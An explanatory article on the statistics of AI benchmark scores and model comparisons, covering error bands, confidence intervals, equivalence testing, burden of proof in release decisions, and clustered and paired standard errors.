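# Statistical uncertainty in AI capability evaluations and incident counts

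## What an error band says

Most published figures about artificial intelligence are *estimates*, calculated from limited data to approximate a true value that can't be observed directly. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model is expected to complete at a stated success rate. Trials measure how much an AI assistant helps people with a job, and incident counts record how many times a deployed system did harm. Each figure comes from a limited number of questions, tasks, people or events, and another batch would have given a somewhat different result. An error band, shown as "± 9 points" after the number or as a bar through the dot on a chart, is a range around the estimate that allows for the difference between it and the true value.

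AI developers were slow to adopt error bands. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) observed that they tended to print the highest score in bold without testing whether its lead could be due to chance, and that question-and-answer benchmarks mostly lacked error bars. The statistics he recommended are old and mostly simple.

### Seventy right out of a hundred

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The estimate is 70%. To see how far it might lie from the true value, score each answer 1 or 0 and call the true success rate *p*. A single score lies 1 − *p* above the average with probability *p*, and *p* below it with probability 1 − *p*. The average squared distance, which statisticians call the variance, works out at *p*(1 − *p*). If the questions are independent of one another, their variances add up, so the total of *n* scores has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing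 the total by *n* to get an average divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and a square root brings this back to the units of the score. Nobody knows *p*, so the estimate stands in for it:

standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that sampling alone would produce. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent scores closely follow the bell-shaped normal curve, and 95% of that curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The *95% confidence interval* therefore extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. With a standard error of 4.6, that is about 9 either side, so the interval runs from about 61 to 79.

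With 700 right out of 1,000 the estimate is still 70%, but the standard error drops to 1.4 points and the interval to about 67 to 73. Ten times as many questions made the band only about three times narrower, because the number of questions sits under a square root. Halving a band takes four times the questions. An evaluator who wanted 70% give or take a single point would need roughly 8,000 of them, which is more than most benchmarks have. (The bell-curve shortcut also goes wrong with small sets of questions and with scores near 0 or 100%, where other methods do better.)

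### Which questions the score is about

The derivation treated the 100 questions as independent draws. Two views are in use about what they are drawn from, and they lead to different error bands from the same data.

A score can be interpreted as applying only to the exact questions in the benchmark. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, points out that anyone who repeated the evaluation would use the same questions, so differences in difficulty between them add no sampling noise. The remaining noise comes from the model's own inconsistency. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can pass a question on one attempt and fail it on the next.

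The other answer is that the questions represent a wider population of similar ones. Miller asks the reader to imagine that the benchmark's questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language account of his paper, calls this the "question universe". In its February 2026 announcement, *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls performance on the benchmark's questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance across the broader universe *generalized accuracy*.

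On the second reading, a score needs an interval even when the model has answered every question in the benchmark, because the 100 questions are themselves a sample from a much larger population. The model might have scored higher or lower on another 100 of the same kind, just as a student who gets 70 on one exam paper would probably not get exactly 70 on another of the same standard.

Not everyone accepts this. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations on using language models to sift abstracts for literature reviews, argues that an evaluator with the true and predicted label for every abstract in a review has the complete population, so "the concept of sampling error is meaningless". That seems right for that review, apart from the model's inconsistency, because the job was only to sift those abstracts. But the same recommendations call for intervals when the aim is to find out whether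 one model is generally better than another, so the right approach depends on what the reader wants to know. Few people care about 100 particular coding exercises for their own sake. A claim that a model is good at coding is about coding tasks in general, so the exercises have to be treated as a sample of those tasks.

The choice between the two readings matters more when the model is more consistent. At one extreme, the model in the running example always solves the same 70 questions and always fails the same 30. Every repeat then gives 70%, so the standard error is zero on the exact-questions reading but still 4.6 points on the population reading. At the other extreme, the model has a 70% chance of solving each question. All the variation then comes from its inconsistency, and the standard error is 4.6 points on both readings.

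On one set of coding problems, real models were nearer the first case. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and ran each problem five times. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, about three quarters of the variance in a single answer came from differences between problems and a quarter from inconsistency between runs. With that split, a score of 70 out of 100 would have an error band of ± 9 points as an estimate for the population of questions, and about ± 4.5 as an estimate for those 100 questions. Zhou and colleagues also tried treating the 495 runs as 495 independent questions, which gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for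 the 99 they used.

The two readings can therefore support different conclusions. NIST found pairs of models whose benchmark accuracy differed by more than sampling would explain, but whose generalized accuracy did not. These results are consistent. One model did better on the benchmark's questions, but the data don't show whether it would do better on a new set.

The population reading has a problem too. The formula assumes that the questions were drawn at random, and benchmark questions rarely are. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems on the site, and they admit that calling these a random sample of anything is "an idealisation". If the selection is skewed, the band applies to a population of questions skewed in the same way.

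### What the 95% refers to

A 95% confidence interval is a range made by a procedure that, if its assumptions hold, covers the true value in 95% of repeated studies. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), on the mathematics platform MathArena, describes a way to check that rate. Running the same model on the same benchmark many times would have cost too much, so the evaluators kept the benchmark fixed, simulated 1,000 evaluations with four answers to each question, and counted how often the intervals contained the true expected score. About 950 of the 1,000 intervals should contain it if the procedure is sound.

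*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that the 95% describes how often intervals from very many studies would contain the true value. Any single interval, such as 61 to 79, either contains the true value or doesn't. It is a common mistake to read the interval as "there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 61 and 79". A standard name for this mistake is the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy, from *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*. It confuses what the analyst knows before seeing the data, that the method will probably produce an interval containing the true value, with what the analyst knows afterwards.

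Almost everybody makes this mistake, including trained researchers. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results. In one of these studies, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and about 2% marked all six as false. Experience made no noticeable difference.

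A *credible interval* is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. Besides a model of how the data arise, the analyst has to supply a *prior*, which a confidence interval doesn't need. The prior states how probable each possible value was before the data came in. With a flat prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally probable, 70 right answers out of 100 give a 95% credible interval of about 60 to 78%. The confidence interval is 61 to 79%, so misreading it as a credible interval does little harm here. The misreading does more harm when there is good information from outside the study. Suppose the same AI model had earlier answered 160 out of 200 questions of the same kind correctly. An analyst who builds that result into the prior gets a credible interval of about 72 to 81%, whereas the confidence interval from the latest 100 questions is still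 61 to 79%.

If a second evaluator tested the model on another 100 questions from the same population, the new score would fall inside the first score's 95% confidence interval only about 83% of the time. Both scores have sampling error, so the gap between them is typically √2 times as large as the gap between one of them and the true score.

Greenland and colleagues interpret an interval such as 61% to 79% this way: if the assumptions hold, values inside it are more compatible with the data than values outside it. Several statisticians want to rename it a "compatibility interval" for that reason. A true rate of 65% would make 70 right out of 100 an unremarkable result, while a true rate of 50% would make it a very surprising one. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* claims that the interval's meaning becomes "impossible to describe" once actual numbers replace the formula, which seems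 too gloomy.

Some error bars show one standard error on each side instead of a 95% interval. Under the normal curve, such a bar covers the true value about 68% of the time. For a score of 70 out of 100, it runs from about 65 to 75. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions, has a clearly labelled example. Scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.89, which divided by √37 gives a standard error of 0.15. Variation from run to run added 0.08. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is ± 0.17, which the paper labels as one standard deviation. The matching 95% band would be ± 0.33. Without the label, a reader could think the result is about twice as precise as it is. Evaluators still disagree about which kind of bar to print, so it helps to check the caption first.

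### No change, and the p-value

Many figures compare two things, such as two models, this year and last year, or people with and without an assistant. The value that means no change is 0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio. If the figures are differences in points, an interval from 0.72 to 2.88 excludes 0. If they are ratios of incident rates, 1 is well inside the same interval, and the true rate could have fallen by 28% or nearly tripled.

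The *p-value* is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from no change as the one observed, if there were truly no change and every other assumption held. It falls below 0.05 exactly when the matching 95% interval excludes no change. For example, a gain of 4 points with a standard error of 3 has an interval from about −2 to 10 and a p-value of 0.18. Those data are compatible with no change and also with a gain of 8 points. The conclusion a reader may draw depends on how large a change would matter and how large a change the study could have detected.

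### Sampling error and systematic error

Everything so far concerns *sampling error*, which arises because the evaluator saw only some of the questions, runs, people or events. Sampling error shrinks as the evaluator collects more data, but *systematic error* remains however much data of the same kind they collect. Suppose a model's true success rate is 75%, but faulty answer keys mark some of its correct answers wrong and lower its score by five points. With 100 questions it scores around 70%, and the interval from 61% to 79% is wide enough to include the true rate. With 10,000 questions and the same proportion of faulty keys, it again scores around 70%, and the interval narrows to 69% to 71%. The result now looks far more trustworthy, even though the true rate is well outside the interval.

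A printed band usually covers only sampling error, because its formula contains the score and the number of questions but nothing about the quality of the grading. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language-teaching skills that follows Miller's recommendations, is unusually explicit about this limit. Its standard error allows for the choice of its 1,000 tasks and for variation over three runs of each, and the accompanying note states that the intervals leave out uncertainty about the judge and the marking criteria. Random variation in the judge's verdicts does enter the band through the repeated runs, but a consistently lenient judge raises every score without widening the band.

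Automated marking does not reduce the problem. Zhou and colleagues relied on LeetCode's hidden tests, which can accept a wrong program, and they had no extra tests to bound how often that happened. Greenland and colleagues add the assumption, which is easier to forget, that nobody chose the analysis for its result. If a developer tries five prompts and publishes the best score, that score is probably too high, but its standard error is about the same as if the developer had tried only one prompt.

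## How to read a change whose interval includes no change

Suppose an evaluator tests a model before and after an update and reports the change in its success rate, in percentage points. The evaluator decided beforehand that a change of less than 3 points in either direction wouldn't alter any decision, so 3 points is the *smallest change that matters*. Here are three results the test could give, all invented:

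- Result A is +4 points, with a 95% interval from −10 to +18.
- Result B is +0.5 points, with an interval from −1 to +2.
- Result C is +4 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +8.5.

All three intervals include zero, so a report that sorts results into "significant" and "not significant" would label all three "not significant". Many readers would take that label to mean the update changed nothing.

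The evaluator learns almost nothing from A, which is compatible with a very large fall, a very large rise or no change. B is far more useful because its whole interval lies between −3 and +3. Any change was probably too small to matter, and the evaluator can act on that without knowing whether the score went up or down. C suggests a rise, but it could be trivial or nearly three times the size that matters.

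The difference comes mostly from how much data the evaluator collected. If both versions of the model score around 70% and each answers a separate set of questions, a band as wide as A's requires about 80 questions per version, C's about 800, and B's about 7,200.

A flat prior on the size of the change turns each result into probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error (points) | 7.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
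| p-value against no change | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Probability of any rise | 71% | 74% | 96% |
| Probability of a rise above 3 points | 56% | under 0.1% | 67% |
| Probability of a fall of more than 3 points | 16% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

The chance that the score rose is about 70 to 75% in both A and B, but the likely size of the change is very different. A rise above 3 points has a 56% chance in A and about a one in 2,000 chance in B. Even the 56% is weak evidence of such a rise, because a flat prior puts the chance at about 50% before anyone runs the test. A developer who publishes only "the probability that the model improved" leaves out the size of the change, which matters most here.

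### Absence of evidence

The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland stated the general rule in the title of a 1995 note in the *BMJ*: "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain that a result can be non-significant because there is no meaningful difference or because the study was too small or too noisy to detect one. The p-value can't distinguish these cases, as the nearly equal p-values of A and B show. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, adds that a conventional p-value can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but not for it.

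Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched one psychology journal for the words "no effect" and found them in 108 articles. Almost all of these articles based the claim on a non-significant result.

Some non-significant results are good evidence that nothing much happened. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* found that about a fifth of the 207 original articles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015 reported no significant effect on a main outcome. Across 43 such results, the evidence for no effect was strong on average but varied a great deal, and larger studies generally gave stronger evidence. A reader therefore can't judge the strength of that evidence from the phrase "no significant difference" alone.

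Mistakes in the other direction also do harm. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* points out that researchers who rightly call a result unresolved may go on spending time and money on an effect that doesn't exist. So it's useful to have a way to conclude that any effect is too small to matter when the data support it.

### What the study could have detected

The *minimum detectable change* is the smallest true change that a study of a given size would distinguish from zero with a chosen probability, called the study's *power*. By convention, power is set at 80%.

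An estimate counts as significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change is exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all estimates will fall short of that line, so the power is only 50%. For 80% of estimates to clear the line, the true change has to lie further out. On the normal curve, 80% of values lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre, which gives

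minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

One of Lakens's examples confirms the figure. He says 176 people per group are needed to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% power. The standard error of that difference is √(2/176), or 0.107 standard deviations, and 2.8 times 0.107 is 0.30.

The minimum detectable change is 20 points for a study the size of A, 6.4 points for C and 2.1 points for B. If the update really had raised the score by 3 points, a study like B would have detected it more than 97% of the time, a study like C about 26% of the time and a study like A about 7% of the time. Since a 5% test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no change at all, A was hardly a test of a 3-point change. (When a study that small does reach significance, its estimate is at least 14 points, which greatly exaggerates a true change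 of 3.)

This calculation is most useful before the test, when the evaluator can still add questions. For an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two versions that score near 70%, the evaluator would need to test each version on about 3,700 questions. After the test, the interval is a better guide because it also depends on the estimate. If a study the size of C had estimated a change of −6 points, its interval would run from −10.5 to −1.5. That interval excludes a 3-point rise, even though the study had little chance of detecting one.

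### Showing that a change is too small to matter

No statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* notes, short of measuring the whole population. A study can show that any difference is probably smaller than some stated size, and an *equivalence test* does this. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. For B, it goes like this:

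1. Before seeing the data, the evaluator sets the bounds at −3 and +3 points.
2. The evaluator supposes that the true change is +3 and asks how often an estimate as low as +0.5 would turn up. That estimate is 2.5 points below the bound, or 3.3 standard errors, so the p-value is about 0.0005.
3. The evaluator supposes that the true change is −3 and asks how often an estimate as high as +0.5 would turn up. The distance is now 4.6 standard errors and the p-value is about two in a million.
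4. Both p-values are below 0.05, so the evaluator rejects both suppositions and concludes that the true change lies between −3 and +3.

A fails both tests (p = 0.56 and p = 0.16). C passes the test against a 3-point fall (p = 0.001) but fails the test against a 3-point rise (p = 0.67).

Checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the bounds gives the same decision. B's 90% interval runs from −0.8 to +1.8, so B passes. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its own side. The overall risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true change can't be both above +3 and below −3.

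Lakens gives the example of a small study which found that people who saw organic food made harsher moral judgements. A replication with 184 people found a difference of only 0.03 on a seven-point scale, which wasn't significant. The replicators set their bounds at 0.384 scale points, the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. Both one-sided tests were significant, with the larger p-value at 0.004. The replication therefore ruled out any effect larger than 0.384 points, which a non-significant difference alone would not have done.

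Lakens combines the equivalence test with the ordinary test against zero, so an effect can be different from zero, equivalent to zero for practical purposes, both or neither. For example, a very large study might find a rise of 1 point with an interval from 0.4 to 1.6. That effect is both, because the change is real but too small to matter. B is equivalent but not different. A and C are both "neither", but a reader learns much more from C, so a report should give the estimate and interval along with the verdict.

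Often only one direction matters. A developer who replaces a model with a cheaper one may want to know only that the success rate hasn't fallen by 3 points or more. A *non-inferiority test* checks this by using the test against the lower bound alone. If A, B and C were comparisons of a cheaper model with the original, B and C would pass and A would fail. If the score measures something hazardous, such as success at breaking into computer systems, the test against the upper bound matters instead, and only B passes it.

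The weak point of all these tests is the choice of bounds, though some fields have a standard. Tomek and colleagues cite the rule for generic drugs, which compares how much of the drug reaches the blood from the generic and from the original product. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two amounts must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a bound of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale for patients with lower back pain, because that's the point at which patients report feeling "slightly better" instead of "equal".

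Without a standard margin, the evaluator has to justify one, preferably before seeing the data. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) discusses margins chosen afterwards. A shows the danger. Its 90% interval runs from about −8 to +16, so an analyst who picked bounds of ±16 after seeing it could declare the two versions equivalent.

Lakens suggests that psychologists who have no better basis for their bounds set them at the smallest effect their study has the power to detect. That would be a bad rule for safety evaluations, though it may be reasonable for a laboratory with a fixed budget and no practical decision to make. Under it, the less an evaluator spent on testing, the larger the increase in danger that would count as negligible. With a study the size of A, the bounds would be about 20 points.

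### Overlapping intervals

The intervals discussed so far are for the change itself. Many charts instead show a separate interval for each score. Readers compare these intervals by eye and, if they overlap, conclude that the difference could be due to chance.

Suppose one model scores 70% and another 76%, each with a standard error of 2 points. Their intervals overlap, running from about 66 to 74 and from about 72 to 80. If the scores are independent, the 6-point difference has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, and its interval runs from about 0.5 to 11.5, which excludes zero (p = 0.03). Statistics Done Wrong's *When differences in significance aren't significant differences* gives a similar example with recovery times and criticizes the many scientists who glance at such a plot and skip the test.

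Checking whether two error bars overlap can miss a significant difference because it adds the two margins of error together. For two equally precise scores, 95% intervals stop overlapping when the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart. But independent errors partly cancel, so the interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap passes 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, standard errors. A gap between 2.77 and 3.92 standard errors is therefore significant even though the bars overlap. When the bars just touch, the p-value is about 0.006.

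Bars that show one standard error on each side mislead in the opposite direction. They stop overlapping at 2 standard errors, when the interval for the difference still includes zero. The remedy in both cases is to calculate an interval for the difference. (If both models answered the same questions, their scores aren't independent and the standard error of the difference has to allow for that.)

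### Significant here, not significant there

If an update raises a model's coding score by 25 points and its mathematics score by 10, each with a standard error of 10, only the coding gain is statistically significant. These results don't show that the update failed to help with mathematics, or even that it helped more with coding. The gains differ by 15 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 14 if the two estimates are independent.

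The data don't support either claim. The two gains differ by 15 points, with a standard error of 14.1, so the interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +43. The numbers come from *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, which reports finding the mistake in work by a leading political scientist and by a psychologist. Gelman and Hal Stern wrote a paper about the mistake in 2006. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (McShane, Gal and colleagues, 2017) quotes that paper's main point: "the difference between 'significant' and 'not significant' is not itself statistically significant."

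The problem also affects results that aren't close to the significance threshold. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.2, which most people would ignore, with one of 0.005, which most would call strong evidence. These correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they came from two identical experiments, the estimates would differ by 1.53 standard errors, and the standard error of that difference would be 1.41 times that of a single estimate. Two runs of the same experiment could easily differ by that much.

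People make the same mistake when they count studies. If one evaluation finds a significant rise and a repeat finds a non-significant one, a reader may call the evidence conflicting. But C (+4, from −0.5 to +8.5) would be labelled non-significant and an otherwise identical study with an estimate of +5 (from +0.5 to +9.5) significant, even though their results agree almost perfectly.

### Whether to keep the threshold

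Some statisticians think these errors are a good reason to stop calling results significant or non-significant. Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blakeley McShane argued for this in a 2019 commentary. Ioannidis, who opposes the proposal, counted 854 signatories to the commentary in *The Importance of Predefined Rules and Prespecified Statistical Analyses* (2019).

McShane and colleagues argue against a significance threshold partly because an effect of exactly zero is rarely plausible in medicine and the social sciences. The same seems true of most model updates, since changing a model's weights will nearly always change its success rate by some amount. A significance test then tests whether the study was large enough to detect a difference that almost everyone already believed existed. The null hypothesis also assumes zero systematic error, so a small p-value may only mean that the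 grading was faulty. Replacing p-values with intervals doesn't help if readers only check whether the interval contains zero, because that is the same test.

Amrhein, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Abandoning statistical significance is both sensible and practical*, add that the threshold distorts what gets published. Journals that favour significant results fill up with overestimates, and researchers have a reason to adjust their analyses until the results are significant. Amrhein and colleagues want decisions to depend on the costs, benefits and likelihoods of all the possible outcomes. They respond to the worry that research would descend into anarchy by saying that the journal *Epidemiology* banned statistical significance in 1990 and is now a leader in its field.

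Ioannidis thinks that the reformers object to unwarranted claims of "no difference" but do little about unwarranted claims of a difference. Many decisions are yes or no, such as whether to license a drug, and most studies leave room to manipulate the analysis. With a threshold, a researcher who gets a p-value of 0.09 has to manipulate the statistics or talk about a "trend", and others may notice. Without one, the researcher can simply announce an effect and deny any later refutation. Ioannidis calls 0.05 a weak and easily abused filter, and he wants researchers to fix their analysis and their rules of interpretation in advance, taking costs into account.

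This argument is especially strong when the people who report a result also gain from it. A developer may describe result C as a promising improvement on a coding benchmark, but could describe the same numbers as "no significant increase" on a benchmark of hazardous abilities. A rule written down before the test would remove that choice.

A threshold stated in advance doesn't have to be 0.05, and the test doesn't have to be against zero. Mayo (2019) points out that, under the theory behind these tests, researchers should balance false alarms and misses according to the context, and report the exact p-value as well. Lakens (2024), in *How were we supposed to move beyond p < .05*, examines a proposed replacement for significance testing that accepts an effect only if the lower end of its 95% interval exceeds the smallest meaningful effect. He observes that this is still a test with a yes-or-no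 answer, and that the real change is comparing the result with a meaningful effect instead of with zero.

Another group of reformers would keep the threshold but lower it from 0.05 to 0.005 for new discoveries. Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, reports their finding that studies in psychology and experimental economics with p-values below 0.005 replicated about twice as often as those between 0.005 and 0.05. The stricter threshold also makes real changes easier to miss. For a study the size of C, it raises the minimum detectable change from 6.4 points to 8.4. That tradeoff may suit a journal that prints too many false discoveries, but it's a poor one for someone looking for a dangerous change.

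A third approach is to report *posterior probabilities*, meaning how probable each size of change is given the data and a prior. Their great advantage is that most readers want to know these probabilities, and a decision-maker can combine them with how good or bad each outcome would be. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* recommends choosing the action with the best expected outcome. Suppose that releasing a model after a rise of more than 3 points in a hazardous ability would be ten times as bad as a delay. Delay is then the better choice whenever the probability of such a rise exceeds 10%. With a flat prior, that probability is 56% for A, 67% for C and under 0.1% for B, so the developer should delay after A or C and release after B.

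The standard objection is that the answer depends on the prior. Suppose that past updates to this model changed the score by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With that as the prior, the probability of a rise of more than 3 points in C falls from 67% to 40%. Some analysts put a large share of the prior on a change of exactly zero, called a *spike*. With half the prior on zero and the other half spread around it with a standard deviation of 5 points, the probability of any rise in C falls from 96% to about 56%. Machete explains that much of the disagreement over whether p-values exaggerate the evidence is due to such spikes, and that spread-out priors give results that agree with significance tests.

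In this example, the choice of prior affects the probabilities more than the decision. With the spike, C still has a 33% chance of a rise above 3 points, well over the 10% at which delay becomes the better choice. An analyst can show results for several priors so that readers can see whether the decision changes. If it does, the data weren't strong enough to determine the decision on their own.

The camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, says that comparing an estimate with zero can be useful "in its place" but objects to making it the default. *Beyond the p Value Dichotomy*, a 2026 review of the methods literature, found no study that supported the p-value alone as a sufficient basis for a decision. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether people behave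 better with a rule or without one, and a single journal's good reputation doesn't settle that. For a decision such as whether to release a model, a rule fixed in advance and based on the smallest change that matters seems safer, because it limits what an interested party can do with an ambiguous result. A report that nobody has to act on immediately can give the estimate and interval without a verdict.

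### Who has to prove what

A rule also has to specify what happens when the result is inconclusive. Suppose the evaluator's test measures a hazardous ability, and a rise of 3 points or more would be dangerous. The company could release the updated model unless the evaluator shows that it has become more dangerous, which requires a 95% interval entirely above zero. Under that rule, A, B and C all lead to release. Or the company could hold the model back until someone shows that it is safe, which requires the upper end of the 90% interval to be below 3 points. Then only B leads to release. The outcome for A and C therefore depends on who has the burden of proof.

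Each rule has its own way of going wrong, and both do worst with small studies:

| Questions per version | Chance of releasing a model whose true rise is 5 points, if the evaluator must show danger | Chance of holding back a model that hasn't changed, if someone must show safety |
|---|---|---|
| About 80 (like A) | 90% | 89% |
| About 800 (like C) | 41% | 63% |
| About 7,200 (like B) | almost none | 1% |

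Who bears the burden of proof affects the incentives more than the error rates. If the evaluator has to show that a model is dangerous, a developer who wants to release it benefits from a small, noisy test. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, a small test mostly hurts the developer, who then has a reason to pay for a larger one. This is a strong argument for putting the burden on the side that can collect more data.

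This argument isn't decisive, because proving safety can take a great deal of testing. Halving the margin from 3 points to 1.5 takes about four times as many questions, and no amount of testing can show that there was no increase at all. When the hazard is mild and the product is useful, it may be better to accept some risk of releasing it after a harmful change. A company could also treat "unresolved" as a separate outcome and limit the release while testing continues.

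Ioannidis's argument for a strict filter comes from fields where the usual worry is falsely claiming that something works. With a hazardous ability, falsely claiming that nothing has changed is often the worse mistake, and a strict test against zero makes it more likely.

A bad test can make an unsafe model appear to meet a requirement to show safety. If the questions are so hard that both versions score close to zero, the difference between their scores will also be close to zero, with a narrow interval. The new version will then easily pass the equivalence test, even if it has become much more dangerous at slightly easier tasks. Before relying on such a result, the evaluator should check that a model already known to have more of the ability scores higher on the same questions.

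## Benchmark scores and comparisons between models

Current practice on large benchmarks is based on formulas that Miller compiled in November 2024. Evaluators still adopt such methods unevenly, according to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, an article from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. Miller's formulas suit benchmarks with hundreds of questions or more, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that they fail on smaller ones.

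### The error in a single score

Miller splits the score on question *i* into two parts:

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the average score the model would get if it answered the question over and over, and εᵢ is the luck of one particular answer. If a model solves a problem 80% of the time, xᵢ is 0.8, and εᵢ is +0.2 when it succeeds and −0.8 when it fails. With *n* questions and an average score s̄,

standard error = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ),

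where Σ means adding up over all the questions.

Dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, where n is the number of questions, gives the standard error of a benchmark score. For right-or-wrong questions, the result is almost exactly the same as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the fraction answered correctly. The method also works for partial credit, where the right-or-wrong formula goes wrong. If 1,000 essays get marks that average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points, but the right-or-wrong formula gives 1.6. Miller found this mistake in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models, which used the right-or-wrong formula for every benchmark.

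### Questions that share a passage or a codebase

Some benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage of text. A model that misreads the passage will probably get several of them wrong, so the questions aren't independent and the ordinary standard error is too small. Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*, where a cluster is a group of related questions:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + S/n²)

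SE is the ordinary standard error. S is the sum, over every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster, of the product of the two scores' differences from the average score. If a model tends to get whole clusters right or wrong, most of the products are positive and the error grows. If the scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

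For clusters of equal size *m*, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two scores in the same cluster. The MGSM figures imply a ρ of only about 0.28, but that is enough to make the 2,500 questions about as informative as 700 independent ones.

Coding tasks cluster by codebase. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, took its 2,294 tasks from twelve Python projects. With so few clusters, even clustered standard errors are unreliable. The paper's benchmark, built by the freelance network Toptal, largely avoids this problem by spreading 100 tasks over 87 projects. But only 17 engineers wrote those tasks. If tasks by the same engineer tend to suit the same models, the published intervals are somewhat too narrow, because they treat the tasks as independent.

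### Several answers to each question

An evaluator can reduce the luck in a score by asking each question several times and averaging the answers. With *K* answers to each question,

variance of the average score = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n.

Var(x) is the variance across questions of xᵢ, the model's long-run average score on question i. E[σ²] is the variance of εᵢ, the random deviation of a single attempt from that average, averaged over questions. Averaging repeated attempts at each question reduces only the variance from these random deviations.

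In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. This makes Var(x), the variance between questions, 1/12 and E[σ²], the average variance between repeated answers to the same question, 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Real gains may be much smaller. For the median model in the LeetCode tests by Zhou and colleagues, random variation between repeated answers made up only a quarter of the variance, so unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by about 13%. When new questions are available, adding them reduces uncertainty more than collecting the same number of extra answers to existing questions.

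Miller advises against trying to remove luck by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions ranges evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the luck but triples Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single answer is 1/4 at either setting, but at temperature 0 repeats can't reduce it. For multiple-choice questions that the model answers without writing out any reasoning, a better method is to use the model's probability for the correct option as the score.

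### Two models on the same questions

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 1,000 questions once and score 72% and 70%. An analyst who has only those two scores must treat them as separate samples. Their standard errors are 1.42 and 1.45 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.42² + 1.45²), or 2.03 points. The 95% confidence interval for A's 2-point lead runs from −2.0 to +6.0 points.

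An analyst who has the individual answers can do better. Suppose they look like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 660 | 60 |
| A wrong | 40 | 240 |

On 900 questions the models did equally well, so A's whole lead comes from the other 100, which A won 60 to 40. Write dᵢ for A's score minus B's on question *i*. It is +1 on 60 questions, −1 on 40 and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.02. The average of dᵢ² is 0.1, which makes the variance 0.1 − 0.02² = 0.0996, and

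paired standard error = √(0.0996 / 1,000) = 0.00998, or 1.00 points.

The paired interval runs from about +0.04 to +3.96. It is half as wide as the first one, and it excludes zero.

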